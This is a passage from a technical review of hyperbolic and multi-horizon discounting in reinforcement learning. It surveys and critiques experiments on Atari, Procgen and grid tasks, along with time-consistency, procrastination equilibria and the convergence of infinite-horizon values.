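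Fedus and colleagues' rule for spacing the heads gives discount factors from about 0.969 to 0.99, or effective horizons of roughly 33 to 100 steps. An episode could last up to 27,000 steps. The Atari experiments therefore compared an agent that mixed fairly short horizons with one that used only the longest of them. They provide little evidence about whether the long tail of a real hyperbola would help.

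The Pathworld experiments show the same sensitivity to the cap, γ_max. The error was 0.002 with a cap of 0.999 and 0.233 with a cap of 0.99. With the Atari value of k, a cap of 0.999 would give a weight of about 0.10 at 500 steps, much closer to the hyperbola's 0.167, if the network could still learn reliably.

### Later tests of multi-horizon agents

Atari agents train and test on the same games, so they can do well by memorising. In *Efficient Multi-Horizon Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ali, Nafi and colleagues instead used Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. Their agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps and then played levels they hadn't seen, with five runs per game.

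The multi-horizon agents matched or beat a single-horizon agent on every game except Heist and Starpilot. Acting on hyperbolic values was slightly better than acting on the largest γ in most games, and it also had the higher combined score across all 16. Ali and colleagues conclude that using several horizons to choose actions can help beyond the benefit of the auxiliary task.

Their settings also gave hyperbolic discounting a fairer test. They kept the cap at 0.99 but used k = 0.1, which spreads the five heads' discount factors from about 0.91 to 0.99. By the formula above, a reward ten steps away then has a relative weight of 0.45, close to the true hyperbola's 0.50. At 100 steps the match is worse, with a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.09.

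Even so, the hyperbolic agent may have done better simply because it was less far-sighted. Ali and colleagues compared it with agents that acted on the largest or the smallest γ, and they tried the smallest on only four games. An agent acting on a single γ in between might have done just as well.

In a hyperbolic agent, each head's weight is the same in every state. In *Q(γ_H)*, Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026) let the weights vary with the state. Their agent first combines its heads' estimates into one provisional score per action, then uses those scores to calculate a measure of confidence. It gives more weight to short-horizon heads when the scores are similar, which means low confidence, and to long-horizon heads when one action stands out. The confidence measure is based on entropy, which is highest when all the actions look equally good.

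They tested this on MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The agent used five discount factors from 0.70 to 0.99 and averaged 203.58 steps per episode during training (fewer is better). An otherwise identical agent with equal, fixed weights averaged 216.50. The difference was statistically significant across ten runs.

The equal-weight agent did no better than the best agent with a single discount factor, which took 216.51 steps. The features in this version of MountainCar were fixed in advance, so the extra heads could not improve them. The result fits the idea that extra horizons help mainly by improving a network's features.

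On Acrobot, another task with delayed rewards, the adaptive agent took 2.1% fewer steps than the best single-γ agent. It did worse than the best single-γ agent on the other six tasks in that set, though sometimes only slightly. Albelaihi and Altahhan had picked the γ for each comparison after seeing the results.

They also tested a neural-network version on three simple control tasks. It beat an agent labelled "Hyperbolic" by 4.9% on MountainCar and 9.2% on Acrobot. That agent spaced its discount factors differently from Fedus and colleagues' agent and weighted them all equally, so the result isn't a direct comparison with the 2019 method.

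The entropy measure is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but widens the gaps between the action scores and makes the agent look more confident. Albelaihi and Altahhan found that large changes in reward scale could noticeably affect performance.

### How much was new?

The 2019 paper circulated as a preprint. Schaeffer reports in online notes that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rejected it, and that one reviewer thought it added little to the work of Sozou and of Kurth-Nelson and Redish. Fedus and colleagues describe their work as an extension of Kurth-Nelson and Redish's in the abstract on the ML Anthology website.

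The reviewer had a point about hyperbolic discounting itself, because Sozou had already derived it and Kurth-Nelson and Redish had already built an agent that does it. The lemma makes their averaging explicit and extends it to other discount functions.

The paper's stronger contribution is its work with neural networks. Neither earlier work tested whether learning over several horizons improves a network's shared features. The Atari results suggest that it often does, even for an agent that acts on a single γ.

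## How the discount function shapes behaviour over long horizons

Learning over several horizons can improve a network's features, but the discount function also affects behaviour more directly. It can determine which action is best, even when the agent uses a single discount factor.

### Longer horizons are not always better

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a choice between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives nothing at first, then 50, then −50, so its value under a discount factor γ is 50γ − 50γ². The right branch is better only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent discounts the 50 too heavily. Above it, the agent gives the later loss almost as much weight as the gain.

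A hyperbolic agent goes left for every value of k. It values the right branch at 50/(1 + k) − 50/(1 + 2k), which never exceeds about 8.6. Its discount function falls by a smaller proportion in the second step than in the first, so the loss always cancels too much of the gain for the right branch to be worth choosing.

Samiei and colleagues also trained agents with ten different discount factors on three grid tasks, with five runs each.

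| Task | Rewards | Best effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40 scattered items worth 1 each | 16 to 32 steps |
| Goal reaching | 40 for the goal, −0.1 for stepping on lava | 32 to 512 steps |
| Four Rooms | 36 for a jackpot that disappears after 2,116 steps, plus eight items worth 0.5 each | 128 steps, with 32 to 128 competitive |

The main score was total undiscounted reward, yet γ = 1 was not best in any task. In foraging, the best horizon rose from 16 to 32 steps when items were more spread out. Longer horizons also worked better when there were fewer items.

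To avoid choosing γ by hand, Samiei and colleagues built an agent that learns values for several discount factors and combines them using a small gating network, which sets the weights in each state. All the values are for the policy the combined agent follows, as the weighting lemma requires. The gating network learns by reducing the TD error for γ = 1. Accurate values for γ = 1 would minimise this error, so when the network gives more weight to shorter horizons, it is probably because the long-horizon estimates contain errors.

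The agent faced the three tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each, and earned between 36 and 40 points per episode across ten runs, out of a maximum of 40. In goal reaching, the gating network gave more weight to effective discount factors in eight of the ten runs. In Four Rooms, it settled on good ones in four runs and gave more weight to poor ones in five (the reported counts omit one run). The agent still learned to collect the jackpot in every run, but it collected the small items less reliably.

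Samiei and colleagues aided this adaptation by resetting the exploration rate at each switch and choosing a separate learning rate for each task. They did not compare their agent with other methods that adjust γ automatically.

The effect of the discount function's shape also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) compares exponential discounting (γ = 0.8) with hyperbolic discounting (k = 1) in a small grid where an agent commits to one of six targets. The two nearest targets are all-or-nothing gambles, and the farthest is nearly safe. Switching to hyperbolic discounting moves a risk-neutral agent's choice from the second target to the first, but moves two risk-averse agents' choices farther away, from the third to the fifth and from the fourth to the sixth. From the fifth step on, each step reduces a reward's value by less under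 hyperbolic discounting than the 20% under exponential discounting, so waiting for a safer reward loses relatively little value.

### Discounting from now or from the start

Suppose two hyperbolic agents with k = 1 per day can choose between a reward of 1 on day 20 and a reward of 1.1 on day 21. One agent measures delay from the present, so its discount curve restarts at every decision, while the other measures delay from the start of the episode.

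| Agent | Value of 1 on day 20 | Value of 1.1 on day 21 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, on day 0 | 0.048 | 0.050 | Wait |
| Discounting from now, on day 20 | 1 | 0.55 | Take the 1 |
| Discounting from the start, on day 20 | 1 | 1.05 | Wait |

The last row follows from Sozou's exponential prior over the hazard rate λ. On day 0, its density is proportional to e^(−λ/k), and the probability of surviving n days at hazard λ is e^(−λn). By Bayes' rule, an agent that has survived n days should multiply the two, which gives a density proportional to

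e^(−λ(n + 1/k)).

This is another exponential distribution, with mean 1/(n + 1/k) = k/(1 + kn). The agent should therefore use a hyperbola with this smaller k, which I will write as k′:

1/(1 + k′t) = (1 + kn)/(1 + kn + kt) = d(n + t)/d(n).

The right-hand side is what discounting from the start gives. After 20 days, k has fallen from 1 to 1/21, and the reward of 1.1 due the next day is worth 1.1/(1 + 1/21) = 1.05. Schultheis and colleagues derive the same kind of update for the wider family of gamma priors.

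Uncertainty about the hazard can therefore justify a hyperbolic curve, but it does not by itself justify changing a plan. An agent that always measures delay from the present ignores the evidence about the hazard that its own survival provides. Even if a new hazard were drawn on day 20, an agent that knew this in advance would have planned on day 0 to take the reward of 1.

*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) explains the difference using two properties of discount functions. Let D(n, t) be the weight an agent gives at time n to a reward at time t. Discounting is multiplicative if D(n, t) = D(n, m) × D(m, t) for any time m between n and t. It is time-homogeneous if the weight depends only on the delay, t − n. Under mild conditions, only exponential discounting has both. The table shows the weight at time 0 of a reward at time 2, with k = 1 for the hyperbolas.

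| Discounting | Multiplicative? | Time-homogeneous? | Direct weight | Product of one-step weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Yes | Yes | γ² | γ × γ |
| Hyperbolic, from the start | Yes | No | 1/3 | 1/2 × 2/3 |
| Hyperbolic, from now | No | Yes | 1/3 | 1/2 × 1/2 |

Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent is time-consistent if and only if the ratios between its weights on future rewards stay the same as it ages. Discounting from the start meets this condition, because at time n the agent divides every weight by d(n), which leaves the ratios unchanged. They also prove that small departures from the condition, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses.

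### Policies that depend on elapsed time

Schultheis et al. and Moghimi et al. criticise the 2019 multi-head agent for using a stationary policy, which depends only on the state. Suppose an agent with k = 1 can repeatedly choose between a reward of 1 now and 1.1 tomorrow. If it measures all delays from day 0, it should take the 1 on day 0, be indifferent on day 9 and wait for the 1.1 on any later day. A stationary policy cannot make this switch because the state is the same each day.

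In one of their simulations, Schultheis and colleagues model an agent that chooses between spending its income and investing it. The agent spends at first, then starts investing once it has survived long enough to expect a lower hazard. They call this switch a preference reversal, but the agent follows a single plan throughout.

A stationary policy that discounts rewards by their delay from the present can still show the usual kind of preference reversal. Twenty days ahead, it favours waiting for the reward of 1.1, but it takes the reward of 1 once that becomes available. The two choices occur in different states, so the policy can favour different options without tracking time. Moghimi and colleagues say that a stationary policy cannot model preference reversal, but this is true only of the reversals Schultheis and colleagues describe, in which preferences change with elapsed time.

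The same ambiguity affects Moghimi and colleagues' test, in which an agent invests money to pay for two goals. The early goal costs 100 halfway through, and the late goal costs 150 at the end but is worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 bought the early goal in 44% of simulations, compared with 28% for an exponential agent with γ = 0.99. This shows that the hyperbolic agent was more impatient, not that it changed its plan. Its discount function gives the late goal about 70% of the early goal's weight, as would an exponential function with γ of about 0.977.

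Discounting from the start requires a time-dependent Bellman equation:

Q_t(s, a) = E[r + (d(t+1)/d(t)) × max Q_(t+1)(s′, a′)]

Here t is the time since the episode began, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Temporal-difference learning works again because, at each step, a single ratio converts the weights of all later rewards. For the hyperbola, the ratio is (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + 1)). Because this ratio depends on t, the agent must learn separate values for different times or use a network that takes time as an input.

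Moghimi and colleagues also adapt the multi-head agent to discount from the start. After t steps, they multiply each head's original weight by its γ^t and rescale the weights to add up to 1. This is the hazard update in another form, because each head represents the hypothesis that the agent survives a step with probability γ, and continued survival is evidence for the heads with higher γ. If two heads with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1 start with equal weights, the first has 90% of the weight after one step and about 99% after two.

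### The 2026 Atari test

Moghimi and colleagues tested this time-consistent agent on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game and 40 million frames per run. They left out five particularly hard games, including Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. All the hyperbolic agents used k = 0.05 and ten heads, and capped γ at 0.999. The table compares the time-consistent agent with each alternative.

| Alternative agent | Does it see the time? | Games on which the time-consistent agent did better | Median gain |
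|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, fixed weights | No | 39 of 50 | 18% |
| Hyperbolic, fixed weights | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8% |
| Ten heads, acting on the largest γ | No | 36 of 50 | 17% |
| One head, γ = 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51% |

The second row is the fairest test of time-consistency, because both agents see the time. The advantage is smaller there, but a 33–17 split would still have only about a 3% chance if the two methods were equally good. The comparisons with exponential agents are harder to interpret, because only the time-consistent agent sees the time.

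Greater patience could also explain part of the gain. By step 1,000, the time-consistent agent's k has fallen from 0.05 to about 0.001, while the fixed-weight agents stay as impatient as they started. The scores are undiscounted total rewards, which favours patience. The agent that acts on its largest γ is patient from the start, but it isn't given the time as an input. An agent with both features would help separate the two explanations, but Moghimi and colleagues did not test one.

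### Agents that keep postponing

Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly a time-inconsistent agent can behave. At each step, the agent can collect a reward or move on to a slightly larger one. The rewards are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the agent can collect only one. It considers just the current step and the next, and gives them equal weight. It therefore always plans to move on once more and then collect, so it never collects anything.

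This agent has a fixed two-step horizon, not a hyperbolic discount function. A hyperbolic agent would eventually stop waiting, because the gain from each further step shrinks while the discount for waiting one step stays the same. With k = 0.01, it would take the tenth reward, which is worth 10/11.

Hyperbolic agents can procrastinate. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated an agent that knew its environment and planned by sampling possible futures. It could take a reward of 4 immediately or follow a six-step path to a reward of 1,000. They tried 11 values of the discount parameter k, from 1 to 3. At k = 1.8, the agent planned at each of 200 steps to take one more small reward and then start on the path. It never started, and earned 792 instead of a possible 33,000. They found no broken plans at the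 other ten values.

The procrastination is clear, but the numbers don't fit the hyperbolic formula. With k = 1.8, a reward of 1,000 five steps away should be worth 100, while ten small rewards in a row should be worth only about 9 in total. The agent should have started at once. Lamont and colleagues also report that a higher k made the agent more far-sighted, although the formula implies the opposite. The result at k = 1.8 may therefore come from the planning algorithm or the code.

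A true hyperbola can produce the same behaviour, though. Suppose an agent with k = 1 can earn 1 per day or start a task that pays nothing for five days, then pays 35 and ends the episode. Its options are worth:

- **Start today:** 35/6 = 5.83
- **Start tomorrow:** 1 + 35/7 = 6.00
- **Start in two days:** 1 + 1/2 + 35/8 = 5.88

An agent that discounts from the current day makes the same comparison every day and keeps planning to start tomorrow. If the reward must arrive by day 29, the agent starts on day 24, the last possible day. Discounted from day 0, that outcome is worth 4.94, compared with 6.00 for the original plan. An agent that always discounts from day 0 starts on day 1, as planned.

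An agent that anticipates how its preferences will change can do better. Lattimore and Hutter treat such an agent as a series of players, one for each time step. Each player chooses one action and judges rewards by its own discount function. Lattimore and Hutter look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy under which no player could gain by changing only its own action, whatever happened earlier.

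In their example, the first player can take 4 immediately, or take 1 and leave the next choice to the second player. The second player can then take 3 at once, or take 1 and receive 3 a step later. The first player weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, so it values the immediate 4 at 8. It would value the outcome at 9 if the second player waited. But the second player weights the last two steps 3 and 1, so it would take the 3 at once, an outcome the first player values at only 5. The first player therefore takes the 4. The µAgents' precommitment had a similar effect, but they learned it by trial and error.

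Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an equilibrium always exists in their setting, but there may be more than one. In the example with growing rewards, one equilibrium has the agent collect at odd steps and another at even steps. The agent gets 1/2 immediately under the first and 2/3 a step later under the second.

Finding an equilibrium can also be hard when an agent's γ changes over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for constructing an equilibrium under a mild assumption. But it also proves that deciding whether any equilibrium begins with a particular action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. With a constant γ, an algorithm can find an optimal policy in polynomial time.

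Ko and Huh avoid the Bellman equation. Their method simulates whole trajectories, calculates how small changes in the state would affect the total discounted reward, and uses this to choose actions. In an investment problem with hyperbolic discounting measured from the present, its average error in consumption was 0.003, compared with 0.47 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The method needs a differentiable simulator or learned model, which many tasks don't provide.

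### Rewards that never end

Under the plain hyperbola, a constant reward that lasts forever has infinite value. With k = 1, the weights 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four weights, from 1/5 to 1/8, and the eight after those. Each doubling of the horizon adds at least 1/2, so the total grows without limit. In terms of survival, the exponential prior puts enough probability on hazard rates near zero to make the agent's expected lifetime infinite, even though the agent is certain to die eventually.

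The ratio d(t+1)/d(t) also approaches 1, so the usual convergence guarantee fails.

One way to keep values finite is to use (1 + kt)^(−β) with β above 1, which Schultheis and colleagues prove is sufficient if rewards are bounded. This discount function corresponds to a gamma prior over the hazard rate whose density falls to zero as the rate does. Lattimore and Hutter instead allow the plain hyperbola but exclude environments where expected rewards do not fade quickly enough.

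Moghimi and colleagues describe two ways to give the hyperbola an exponential tail. One, used in the 2019 Atari agent, is to cap γ, which changes the whole curve.

The other option is to cap the ratio d(t+1)/d(t). With k = 1 and a cap of 0.99, the hyperbola is unchanged for about 100 steps, after which d(t) falls by 1% per step. A risk-neutral agent that measures delay from its starting time then needs time-dependent values only until the cap takes effect, and a stationary policy is enough from that point on.
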